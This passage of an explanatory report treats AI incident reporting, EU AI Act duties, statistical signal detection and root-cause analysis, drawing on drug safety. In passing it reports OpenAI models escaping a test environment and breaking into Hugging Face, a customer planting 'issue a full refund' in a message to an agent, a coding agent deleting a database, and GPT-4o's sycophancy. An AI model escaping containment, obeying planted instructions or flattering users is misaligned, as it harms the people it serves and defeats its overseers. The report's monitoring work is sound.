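Small practices made up 90% of the 129 firms and offices involved. Pfefferkorn suggests that lawyers in such practices find AI tools attractive because they have heavy caseloads and too little support. Of the 34 cases where the tool was identified, 18 involved ChatGPT, but some involved specialist legal products from Westlaw and Lexis.

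Small practices make up about 90% of the sample, but this does not show that they are nine times as likely as larger firms to file an invented citation. Comparing the rates requires a denominator, such as the number of filings that firms of each size prepared with AI. In a hypothetical example, all firms together make a million such filings. If small practices make 900,000 of them, the 116 small practices and 11 larger firms in the sample correspond to about 1.3 and 1.1 cases per 10,000 filings, which are similar rates. If small practices make only half the filings, the rates are about 2.3 and 0.2, a roughly tenfold difference.

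Pfefferkorn says small and solo practices dominate the American legal profession, so a large share of the cases would come from them even if everyone were equally careful. Differences in checking may also matter, because a large firm can pay someone to verify every citation before filing, and nobody outside the firm hears about the errors caught that way.

The same caution applies to counts of cases involving people without lawyers. The data that Pfefferkorn downloaded contained 160 American cases by people representing themselves and 114 by lawyers. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributes 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected cases to people representing themselves and 18 to lawyers and law firms. He warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors.

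The database is still useful to a small law practice even though it doesn't give a rate. It shows which mistakes have led to fines, and that even with a specialist tool, a practice still needs to look up each citation before filing.

### Who must report under the EU AI Act

Laws can make incident reporting mandatory. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report serious incidents involving its high-risk AI systems to the national market surveillance authority, which supervises such products.

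Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, contains the current definition. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
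- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" matters because AI often causes harm through people who rely on it. If a nurse sends a patient home because a high-risk system rated his symptoms as mild, the case can still meet the definition even though the nurse made the decision.

The Act as adopted in 2024 requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that does not yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first.

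A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. If it cannot reach the provider, it must take over the provider's reporting. It is therefore worth it for a clinic with four staff to write down the provider's emergency contact in advance.

The duty to report an incident starts only when somebody recognises it. Suppose a ten-person care agency ranks job applicants with software that unfairly marks down older people. This could breach equality law and count as a serious incident, but the agency may see only 20 applicants a year and have no way to notice the pattern. The software's provider is much better placed to find it because it can compare results across hundreds of agencies.

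#### Guidance and new dates

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning as one of the main purposes of the duty to report serious incidents, so that authorities can spot harmful patterns soon after they appear. The draft contains a reporting template. The law firm Latham & Watkins reported that consultation would close on 7 November 2025 and that the final version should apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

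The postponement of the rules for high-risk systems also affects reporting. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, made this change and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law firm Paul Weiss says the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys.

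The postponement covers the parts of the Act that classify high-risk systems and set out deployers' duties. The duty to report under Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it probably also starts on the new dates.

#### Ordinary uses that fall outside

Article 73 requires a report only if the harm is serious and the system is high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who can get a loan, and states that most AI systems pose limited or no risk. The table applies the rules to common uses in small organisations. It is a rough guide, because classification depends on the details and the Commission's guidelines on it are still in draft.

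| Use in a small organisation | Would Article 73 normally apply? |
|---|---|
| Answering customers' questions on a website | No |
| Booking visits, drafting letters or sending payment reminders | No |
| Advising an owner on prices | No |
| Legal research in a law practice | No |
| Arranging job interviews without affecting who gets one | Probably not |
| Ranking job applicants | Yes, from December 2027 |
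| Deciding whether a person can have credit | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Helping to diagnose patients | Often, from August 2028, if the tool is a regulated medical device |

Medical devices already have their own incident rules, so under the 2024 text the AI Act adds only reports about breaches of fundamental rights.

If the heating repair firm's chatbot offers an appointment next week to someone who smells gas, and that person dies when the house explodes, the case meets the definition of serious harm. But an ordinary customer chatbot is not on the high-risk list, so the case would probably fail the second test, and Article 73 would not require the provider to report the death. The deleted database at PocketOS would raise the same problem, because a general coding agent is not on the list either.

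Other laws may still apply. If a clinic's AI assistant sends a patient's details to a stranger, for example, EU data protection law normally requires the clinic to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

A small firm can also become subject to the high-risk rules without realising it. Paul Weiss warns that a business that configures a general-purpose model for a high-risk use may become the provider of the resulting system, with all of a provider's duties. An eight-person recruitment agency that sets up a general chatbot to rank candidates could be in this position. It would then have to report serious incidents itself rather than leave this to the company that made the model.

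### Laws on the most powerful models

Some reporting laws apply to the large AI laboratories rather than to particular uses of AI, and are meant for other kinds of harm. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) discusses an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Act required this report but may not require one for similar incidents in future.

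California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk by thresholds such as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that gives 200 shops the wrong tax advice would fall far below these thresholds, even if several of the shops had to close. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also concentrates on large frontier developers.

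Most small organisations have to arrange reporting through their contracts. Before buying a tool, an owner can ask where to send a report, how soon someone will answer, and whether the provider will warn her when other customers report the same fault. One hairdresser has little power to insist on this, but an association that negotiates for 200 hairdressers might get it written into the standard terms.

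## Telling a real problem from noise and finding its cause

A provider or trade association that collects reports soon accumulates complaints, many brief and some mistaken, along with alarms from logs. Somebody has to decide which complaints point to a fault in a tool, find its cause, and act. Drug regulators do this in two stages. They first use simple statistics to find side effects that people report unusually often for one drug, and then examine those cases.

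### Sorting the reports

One wrong quote from a garage's AI assistant can produce three reports, from the garage, the customer and the trade association. Whoever sorts the reports can find most duplicates by comparing the date, the tool and the quote number. In *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) note that there is no agreed best method for finding duplicates in drug databases. Some duplicates usually remain after cleaning, so they recommend looking through the individual cases as well.

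Next, the same kind of event needs the same name in every report. If one owner wrote "old price", another "undercharged" and a third "quote too low", a computer would count three problems. Drug regulators avoid this with a shared medical dictionary, MedDRA, which exists in many languages. Balendran and colleagues point out that AI in healthcare has no such common vocabulary, so reports of the same fault from several hospitals could be hard to combine. An association could start with about ten categories, such as "wrong price" and "wrong date", and keep the original text in case it needs to split a category later.

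### The proportional reporting ratio

Suppose the association has 1,000 reports left after removing duplicates, and 80 of them are about one quoting tool. The figures are illustrative.

| | Wrong prices | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This tool | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| All other tools | 30 | 890 | 920 |

Wrong prices make up 15% of the complaints about this tool (12/80) and 3.3% of those about all other tools (30/920). Dividing the first share by the second gives the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which is 4.6 here. Methods that compare shares of reports this way are called disproportionality analysis.

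A high ratio can also arise by chance, especially when there are few reports. The chi-square statistic measures how far the counts are from what one would expect if the type of complaint had nothing to do with the tool. Since 42 of the 1,000 reports concern prices, one would expect about 3.4 among the tool's 80, not 12. If *a* and *b* are the two counts in the tool's row, *c* and *d* those in the row below, and *N* the total, then

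chi-square = *N*(*ad* − *bc*)² / [(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)].

This gives 1,000 × 8,640² / (80 × 920 × 42 × 958), or about 25. A common correction for small counts, which Cutroneo and colleagues include, lowers the value to about 22. If the tool and the complaint were unrelated, the value would exceed 4 only about one time in 20.

The usual thresholds come from Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*. They counted a drug and reaction pair as a signal, meaning a suspicion strong enough to investigate, if it had at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-square of at least 4. The quoting tool meets all three thresholds.

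Evans and colleagues applied these thresholds to British reports on 15 new drugs and got 481 signals. Of these, 70% were reactions doctors already knew about, 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses, and 17% needed further evaluation. An association would probably see a similar mixture, with some signals coming from faults the provider is already fixing and others from the customers' own outdated price lists.

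### What can distort the ratio

Duplicate reports alone can create a signal. If the 12 price complaints described only four wrong quotes, each reported three times, the corrected ratio would be (4/72)/(30/920), or 1.7, which is below the threshold.

Publicity can do the same. Suppose the tool had three price complaints among 71 reports. A newspaper then wrote about its wrong prices, and nine more owners remembered and reported similar cases. The ratio would rise from 1.3 to 4.6 without any change in the tool. The new reports may all be true, but owners of other tools had no such reminder. Plotting the reports by week, using both the date of the error and the date of the report, helps to reveal the effect of publicity.

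A popular tool can hide a problem in a less popular one. If the comparison also included a best-selling tool with 1,000 reports, 300 of them about wrong prices, wrong prices would make up 17% of complaints about the other tools, and the small tool's ratio would fall to 0.9. Drug specialists call this masking, and the remedy is to repeat the calculation without the best-seller. In *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, one drug made up 51% of the comparison pool, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a much larger pool of children's reports and also compared the other drugs directly with the dominant one. The paper notes that serious masking is uncommon in large databases, but a trade association's database would be small, so the association has more reason to check.

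Masking is harder to notice when many tools share a language model. Suppose half of the 920 other reports are about tools built on the same model as the quoting tool, and the model misreads price lists in all those tools. Wrong prices would then make up 15% of the complaints about them too, and the quoting tool's ratio would be only 1.6. Grouping the reports by model instead of by product would bring the ratio back to 4.6, but the association can group them this way only if providers disclose which model they use. If every tool used the same model, grouping would not help, and the association would have to compare reports from before and after the model changed.

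The PRR's most basic weakness is that it doesn't account for how much a tool is used. It compares shares of complaints, so it can rise when a tool improves. If the provider fixed the tool's other faults and reports fell from 80 to 30, the same 12 price complaints would give a PRR of about 12. For this reason, Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using such ratios to rank drugs by safety. The same caution applies to an owner choosing between two quoting tools.

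Comparing quoting tools only with each other hides any problem they all share, though it may seem fairer because a note-taking tool has no prices to get wrong. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* explores a similar idea, comparing drugs within one therapeutic area. In such a comparison, a cancer drug's effect on the heart may not stand out among other cancer drugs that also harm the heart. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore prefer to start with all the reports and use narrower comparisons as a second check.

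#### Using the number of users

A provider can correct part of the problem because it knows more than an association does about who uses its tool. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the users. If a group's share of the reports is *β* times its share of the users, and its members send at most *b* times as many reports per harmful event as the average user, then their risk of harm is at least *β*/*b* times the average.

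In the invented group of 200 firms, the two with the old calendar program make up 1% of users. If they send three of 12 reports, or 25%, then *β* is 25. If all firms were equally likely to send a report, these two would send three or more of the 12 only about once in 5,000 times. Even if they were five times as likely as other firms to report a failure, their failure rate would still be about five times the average. Dai and colleagues tested their method on vaccine reports and mortgage decisions. It found groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the data that had first revealed them. The method's weak point is *b*, which the provider usually has to guess.

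#### Signals that nobody follows up

Statistical screening requires few resources and can find drug problems years before manual review does, but it also produces many false alarms. An association that checks 20 tools for ten kinds of complaint makes 200 comparisons, and a few may pass the thresholds by chance.

Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, looked for later research on 56 suspected side effects that researchers had published after this kind of analysis, and found no study that confirmed any of them. Hardly anyone had checked, so some may still be real. In a better-studied case, early reports linked statins, which lower cholesterol, to the nerve disease ALS, but an investigation by the US drug regulator and later population studies found no increased risk (*Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in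 pharmacovigilance*). An association with one part-time analyst should therefore publish a signal as a question for the provider and set a date for an answer.

### From a signal to a cause

Causality assessment is the procedure for judging whether a product caused the reported harm. A doctor who suspects a drug is giving a patient a rash can stop the drug and see whether the rash fades. She can then restart the drug, if that is safe, and see whether the rash returns. Specialists call these steps dechallenge and rechallenge, and they use the results to put each case into one of six categories. The table adapts the categories to a tool that started quoting wrong prices after an update.

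| Category | What the investigator knows |
|---|---|
| Certain | The error stops with the old version and returns with the new one, and nothing else explains it |
| Probable | The error stopped after a return to the old version, and other explanations are unlikely |
| Possible | The timing fits, but an outdated price list would explain the error equally well |
| Unlikely | The wrong quote dates from before the update |
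| Conditional | The garage has promised to send the log |
| Unassessable | The garage has deleted the log |

Balendran and colleagues adapt the medical tests into two procedures for AI. In a reproducibility test, investigators recreate the conditions of the error and vary them to look for similar errors. In an ablation study, they remove or replace one part of the system at a time, such as the scanner that supplies the images or the software that prepares them. Rolling back to an earlier version of the system is equivalent to stopping the drug, and replaying the same request on the suspect version is equivalent to restarting it. Replaying is safer than restarting a drug because a test copy of the software cannot harm anyone.

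#### Three faults behind one complaint

In spring 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had got worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the complaints were at first hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problem. The service that software firms use to build their products was unaffected, which suggested that the cause was in the software around the model.

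The problem turned out to have three causes. On 4 March Anthropic reduced how long the model thinks by default. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline.

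Engineers identified the effect of the last change by ablation, removing lines from the model's standing instructions to see what each one did, and by running a broader set of tests than before. One test showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The bug that deleted the model's reasoning took more than a week to track down, partly because two unrelated internal experiments hid it from staff. Anthropic credits users who sent specific examples it could reproduce.

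InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that what looked like normal variation in quality came from three separate bugs. An investigator who finds one cause for a set of reports should therefore check whether it explains all of them.

#### Finding the step that went wrong

An AI agent may take dozens of steps before it does any damage, and the last step is often not the cause. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer who hides the instruction "issue a full refund" in a message. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund the customer, issues the refund, and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund only carries out the decision made one step earlier.

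An AI model that is given the transcript and asked what went wrong may name the wrong cause. Shah cites an accuracy of about 14% for the best such judges on a 2025 benchmark. Current models may do better, but *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) warns that they tend to settle on a plausible cause before they have examined all the evidence.

Rerunning the steps gives stronger evidence. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as a cause if replacing it in at least one way, then rerunning everything after it, turns the failure into a success. This can mislead when failures are rare, because an agent that fails in only 5% of runs will succeed on almost any rerun, whichever step the investigator changes. Shah's method reruns each step many times to find the latest one at which a new decision still clearly changes the result. After that step, the agent is committed to the refund. Shah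 has tested the method only on simulated examples with known answers, and with imitation tools that cannot make real payments.

### Where the drug comparison breaks down

Unlike a drug, an AI tool may change every week. If the 200 firms send 12 reports a year, most weekly versions will have no reports, and the 12 reports will describe different products under the same name. The old version may also be gone by the time anyone investigates, particularly if an AI laboratory has retired the model behind it. A provider can reduce this problem by keeping each version runnable for a few months and recording every change to the instructions and connected software.

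The same language model can also be used in many products. It may answer patients' questions in one and give quotes for brake work in another, with different instructions and documents in each. A fault in one product is a reason to test the others, but they may not share it. Balendran and colleagues add that an AI system's performance depends on the people it serves and on its surroundings, such as a clinic's way of working and its other software.

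The third difference is that the same request can produce different answers. Suppose a tool quotes the wrong price in 5% of runs under the same conditions. The chance that 20 reruns all go well is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so an engineer who tries 20 times and sees no error has weak grounds for telling the garage that there is no fault. The engineer would need 59 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

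Ablation multiplies this work. With five parts to remove, the engineer needs 59 reruns for each. Even if none of the parts matters, each set of 59 has a 5% chance of containing no errors, so the chance that at least one part will wrongly look like the cause is more than one in five. Repeating the test on the suspected part with fresh reruns guards against this and takes little extra work.

Reruns are also useless if their conditions differ from those of the original run. Shah notes that a model running on a laboratory's shared computers can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Saved copies of the surrounding software can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 situations from a simulated task in which tools failed at random. The restored copies behaved differently from the original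 run in nine situations when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 situations when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies did not include the computer's position in its sequence of random numbers, so all copies of a situation restarted that sequence from the same point. As a result, they always agreed with each other, even when they differed from the original run.

An engineer should therefore compare a replay with the original log, since agreement among replays proves little. The experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, and the task's final result never changed, so it is unclear how much this gap matters in practice. For a garage, the missing information is more likely to be that day's price list.

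### One wrong price and three companies

In an invented case, a garage's assistant quotes £180 for brakes that now cost £220. A software firm, the integrator, built the assistant with a model it rents from an AI laboratory. The garage, the integrator and the laboratory each have part of the evidence.

| Who | What it can show | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Garage | The quote, the correct price, and when staff changed the price list | The software version and what the model received |
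| Integrator | The conversation, the text sent to the model, and its own software changes | Whether the price was right, until the garage says so |
| AI laboratory | Changes to the model and its servers | The garage's price list, if its contract bars it from reading the traffic |

The owner first suspects an old spreadsheet, but finds only the new list in the shared folder. She sends the integrator the quote, the list and the time of the conversation. The integrator's log shows that the assistant fetched the right list. But an update two days earlier had started shortening long documents, and it had cut off the column headings for last year's and this year's prices.

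The integrator replays the request 100 times on the new version and gets six wrong prices. It gets none in 100 runs on the previous version, and none on the new version with the headings restored. The laboratory confirms that it did not change the model that week, which rules out a model change as the cause.

Arguably the model is also partly responsible, because a better one might have asked which column was current. Removing one cause at a time cannot show how much each contributed. Restoring the headings stops the error, and replacing the model might too, so each would look fully responsible. Shah's solution tests the causes in every combination and averages their effects to divide the blame between them. The speed of the fix matters more to the garage, and the integrator can restore the headings the same day.

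Sometimes the missing evidence is in the model's training data. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without access to it failed. An integrator that suspects the model itself is at fault may therefore have to hand the case to the laboratory, with examples it can rerun.

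### Deciding what to do

How quickly a provider should act depends on both the severity of the harm and how many firms it could affect.

| | Few firms affected | Many firms affected |
|---|---|---|
| Could injure someone or expose private data | Switch the function off at every firm with the same set-up, even after one case | Withdraw the function everywhere |
| Costs time or money | Warn those firms and correct the fault in the next version | Roll back to the last good version |

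For severe harm, such as a missed gas leak, the provider should switch the function off before it knows the cause.

Deployers need an early warning because a rollback does not correct quotes already sent. A useful warning includes the affected versions and set-ups, the dates, and what to check, for example "look again at every brake quote since 4 May". During the faults of 2025, Anthropic posted updates on a public page, *Model output quality* (2025), including a notice that one fault affected another model. A garage is unlikely to read an AI laboratory's status page, so the integrator has to pass on such news. For faults that remain, Balendran and colleagues suggest a document like a drug's leaflet that lists known problems by seriousness and frequency, along with the groups for whom nobody has tested the system.

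Rolling back is usually the fastest repair, but it also removes any improvements in the new version, including security fixes. Withdrawing the tool makes sense when no earlier version is safe, but a clinic that has reorganised its work around the tool may struggle without it. Often the provider can instead switch off one function and leave the rest running.

#### How OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update

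The best-known rollback followed an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before release, the standard tests generally looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well.

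That was the wrong measure, since people often like being flattered. The same mistake may have partly produced the update, which added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use, including users' feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

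Once people were using the update, OpenAI had enough evidence to withdraw it but not to establish what had caused the flattery. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that the changes "may have played a part". It was right to withdraw the update without waiting for a better explanation. The company could decide within days because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The provider of an assistant for 200 small firms would need much longer to see a comparable pattern, so it would have even more reason to take two uneasy testers seriously.

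OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it in advance. An owner who asked ChatGPT that weekend whether to borrow money for a second shop had no way of knowing that an enthusiastic answer might be the result of a fault. The company has since promised to announce even small updates and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release.

#### Keeping the fault fixed

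After a fault, the provider should add the case to the tests it runs before every release, as OpenAI did when it added tests for sycophancy. For the garage, the test would contain a long two-column price list and the correct quote. Because the error appeared in about 5% of runs, the test has to run at least 59 times to have a 95% chance of catching it. A few variations with other lists would help to catch similar errors.

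The provider also has to check that the failure rate has fallen in real use. A lack of new reports is weak evidence. If wrong prices used to produce one report a month on average, there would be a 37% chance of a month without any even if nothing had changed, and a 5% chance of three such months in a row. Firms may also have stopped reporting because they gave up on the tool. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o case does not include the rate of flattering answers before or after the rollback. OpenAI later listed reduced sycophancy among the advances of GPT-5, which is a different model.

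Counting errors in the logs is faster. If 2% of quotes were wrong before the repair, about 150 correct quotes in a row give 95% confidence that the rate is now lower. The quotes should come from firms that had the fault, because adding firms that never had it would make any repair look successful. The provider is better placed to do this than its customers. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which only 9% of small firms monitored the AI systems they used. The provider should also count the quotes the assistant refuses to give, because errors in brake prices would also disappear if the assistant had stopped answering questions about brakes.

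## Comparing how well each design has worked

Regulators have withdrawn medicines because of side effects since the 1950s, and their records show which kinds of evidence led to action and how long it took. The record for AI is much shorter and comes mostly from medical devices. Together, the two records give a rough idea of what a provider or trade association can expect from each way of monitoring.

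### What led to drug withdrawals

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, traced medicines that regulators or manufacturers withdrew, almost all between 1953 and 2013. For each, they looked for the best evidence that existed before its first withdrawal.

| Best evidence before the withdrawal | Medicines | Share |
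|---|---|---|
| Case reports | 330 | 71% |
| Reasoning about how the drug works | 56 | 12% |
| Studies that followed patients without randomising them | 43 | 9% |
| Randomised trials | 27 | 6% |
| Systematic reviews | 6 | 1% |

Case reports describe individual patients and are usually written by the doctors who treated them. Their large share is encouraging for schemes that rely on a receptionist or caseworker noticing something odd. But the list includes only harms that somebody discovered, so it cannot show how many harms case reports missed.

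Case reports probably miss the most when the harm is a common event, because a doctor who sees a heart attack has little reason to blame a drug. The painkiller Vioxx stayed on sale in the United States until 2004. According to Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, some researchers argue that its risk to the heart was visible up to four years earlier. Case reports have also become less dominant. They were the best evidence against 85% of the withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s, 64% of those from the 1990s and 35% of the 26 launched between 2000 and 2008.

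Drug withdrawals were slow. For drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch to first withdrawal was ten years, and the median time from the first report of the side effect to withdrawal was three years. Onakpoya and colleagues found that drugs whose side effects were reported early were not withdrawn any sooner after the report. Only 9% of the products were withdrawn worldwide, and 39% were withdrawn in just one country. NEDA and New York City were also warned about their chatbots long before switching them off. Setting a rule in advance for when to stop may therefore help more than adding another source of reports.

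Withdrawal is also the rarest response. *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* reports that about 5–7% of the drugs that were the subject of an alert were withdrawn, while almost half had their official product information changed. In the United States, researchers followed 603 possible signals from reports between 2008 and 2019. Physician's Weekly reports that 78% of the signals the regulator had resolved by the end of 2021 led to some action, most often a new label.

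### What active surveillance added

The US drug regulator, the FDA, supplements reports with its Sentinel system, which searches data on about 100 million people to compare how often an event happens with and without a drug. The Sentinel Initiative (2024) counts 170 safety concerns that the FDA examined this way from 2016 to 2023. Of these assessments, 75 contributed to a regulatory decision, and the FDA changed labels for 12 of the concerns.

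Knowing how many people take a drug also helps to dismiss false alarms. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale, the FDA received many reports of bleeding. A check of patient data showed that bleeding was no more common than with warfarin, an older blood thinner. In a statement quoted by Izem (2015), the FDA called the large number of reports "stimulated reporting".

Sentinel has not replaced reports, though. In the study of 603 signals, researchers looked more closely at 76 resolved signals from 2014 and 2015 and found Sentinel assessments for only four.

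Vaccine monitoring shows each method's strengths more clearly. The Vaccine Safety Datalink combines records from American health plans, which had over nine million members when Davis described the system. Since 2005 it has checked new vaccines every week. One of them was MMRV, a single injection against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. The weekly data showed that children who got MMRV had about twice the seizure risk of children who got the same protection in two injections (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.7 times). The government's advisers then changed their recommendation for the first dose.

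A single doctor could hardly have noticed this, because fever can cause seizures in small children anyway and the older vaccine was already known to raise the risk. A rise in wrong bookings from 1% to 2% would be equally hard to notice at one front desk. The vaccine was licensed in 2005 and recommended in 2006, but even with weekly data, researchers did not alert the advisers until February 2008, according to ICNApedia.

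The same system eased concern about Menactra, a meningitis vaccine. Soon after the vaccine's launch, doctors had reported a few cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. The weekly data showed no increase, and vaccination continued. The numbers were still small, and Davis notes that a firm answer would need a much larger study.

Voluntary reports can reveal harm faster when it is striking. RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, became available in the United States in late 1998. By July 1999, voluntary reports suggested that it could cause a dangerous folding of the bowel. Later studies estimated that the risk was more than 20 times normal in the days after vaccination. Over 500,000 infants had received the vaccine before the manufacturer withdrew it.

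Running such a system takes skilled people, and several programmers may work full-time to turn the health plans' records into usable data. Davis recommends limiting the weekly file to between five and ten items, such as the number of people vaccinated and the number with each outcome, because researchers always want to add more.

In an early test on old data, a new whooping cough vaccine looked worse than the one it replaced, probably because the health plans had become better at recording seizures. Similarly, if 200 firms that use an AI tool improve their logs in the month of a software update, the update will seem to cause errors.

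The other mistake was using a sequential test that compares the normal rate with a single chosen rate. For example, such a test might compare 1% of bookings wrong with 2%. If the true rate rises to only 1.2%, the test will tend to show no change. The Datalink's statisticians replaced it with a version that estimates the size of the increase from the data. False alarms still occurred, and Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011) concluded that some are unavoidable in any active system.

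### Family doctors and a form for each patient

Small organisations do not have data on millions of people, but English family doctors have taken part in active surveillance with little more than a paper form. The method is called prescription-event monitoring, and a charity, the Drug Safety Research Unit, runs it in four steps:

1. The health service's prescription office tells the unit which patients have received a new drug and who prescribed it.
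2. The unit posts the doctor a short form for each patient, usually until it has data on about 10,000 people.
3. The doctor lists every significant event in the patient's notes over the following months, such as a new diagnosis or a hospital referral.
4. The unit calculates how often each event happened and asks for more details about the worrying ones.

This monitoring does not require the doctor to suspect the drug. That matters for a side effect like the cough that ACE inhibitors, a group of blood pressure drugs, can cause, because a doctor may well record the cough but attribute it to a cold. Pneumotox, a database of lung damage from drugs, lists a 1996 paper based on this monitoring whose title calls the cough a reaction "unrecognised for several years".

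By 1998 the unit had completed 65 studies, averaging 10,979 patients each. *Post-marketing studies (1998)* stresses that such studies produce rates, which voluntary reports cannot. Later studies covered concerns such as clots in women taking a contraceptive pill and skin reactions to painkillers. These examples show that the method can investigate a suspected harm, but they are weaker evidence of how many harms it is the first to discover.

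Only about half of the forms came back. A newer version collects more detail and pays doctors a modest sum, and its median response rate was 64%. Payment may have helped, but the studies also changed in other ways. Missing forms can bias the results in either direction, because some doctors may reply mainly about patients who did well and others about patients who did badly.

The form also misses any harm that nobody records in the notes. The epilepsy drug vigabatrin can permanently narrow a patient's field of vision. *Visual electrophysiology in the assessment of toxicity and deficiency states* dates the first report of this to 1997, several years after the drug came into use, and says that patients may be unaware of the loss unless it is severe. A customer who believes a chatbot's wrong answer may likewise be unaware of the harm.

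For AI tools, the provider's customer list could take the place of the prescriptions. A trade association would ask each firm about every wrong booking, whether or not anyone blamed the assistant. In the illustrative example of 200 failures a year, staff noticed 80, suspected the assistant in 40 cases and reported 12. If the association asked about all errors, staff would not need to suspect the assistant before reporting one. Even if firms reported only half of the 80 cases, in line with the return rate for the original forms, the association would hear of 40. It would then need the logs to separate the assistant's mistakes from the receptionist's.

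Japan has a precedent for giving this job to a professional body. Its version of the English scheme ran from 1997 to 2004, but community pharmacists have monitored events under their national association since 2002, according to *Event Monitoring and Evaluation by Community Pharmacists in Japan*.

### Reports and recalls of medical AI

Medical AI in the United States falls under an older reporting system for devices such as hip implants. Manufacturers, importers and health facilities must report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions to a database called MAUDE. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied 823 AI devices and found 943 reports about them from 2010 to 2023.

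Most devices had no reports. Two products, one that identifies bacteria and one that measures blood sugar, accounted for 63% of the total. According to the paper, fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for other medical devices. But its breakdown by product type gives only 82% for the four largest types, so the contrast with other devices may be smaller than it seems.

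Without figures for how much each product is used, these numbers don't show that those two products are dangerous. They may reflect heavy use or a manufacturer that reports conscientiously. A remote patient monitoring system had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that had not reached the right people.

None of the forms recorded where the event happened, so nobody can use them to find out whether failures are more common in small clinics. About 73% did not show whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. The event categories could also mislead. Both reports classified as deaths contained statements that the device was not to blame or that nothing suggested it was. One "injury" followed a wrong heart scan result that turned out to be a human analyst's mistake.

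Some problems do not fit the form. If a tool gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient is healthy, the tool has not necessarily made an error, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients the same 80% chance and only 30 are ill, it is overestimating the risk, but no individual report would reveal this. Babic and colleagues give other examples, such as a tool that gets worse as its patients change, or one that makes more errors for one ethnic group. Doctors may also ignore a useless tool without telling anyone. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months on changes in training data and conditions of use, and check performance for different groups.

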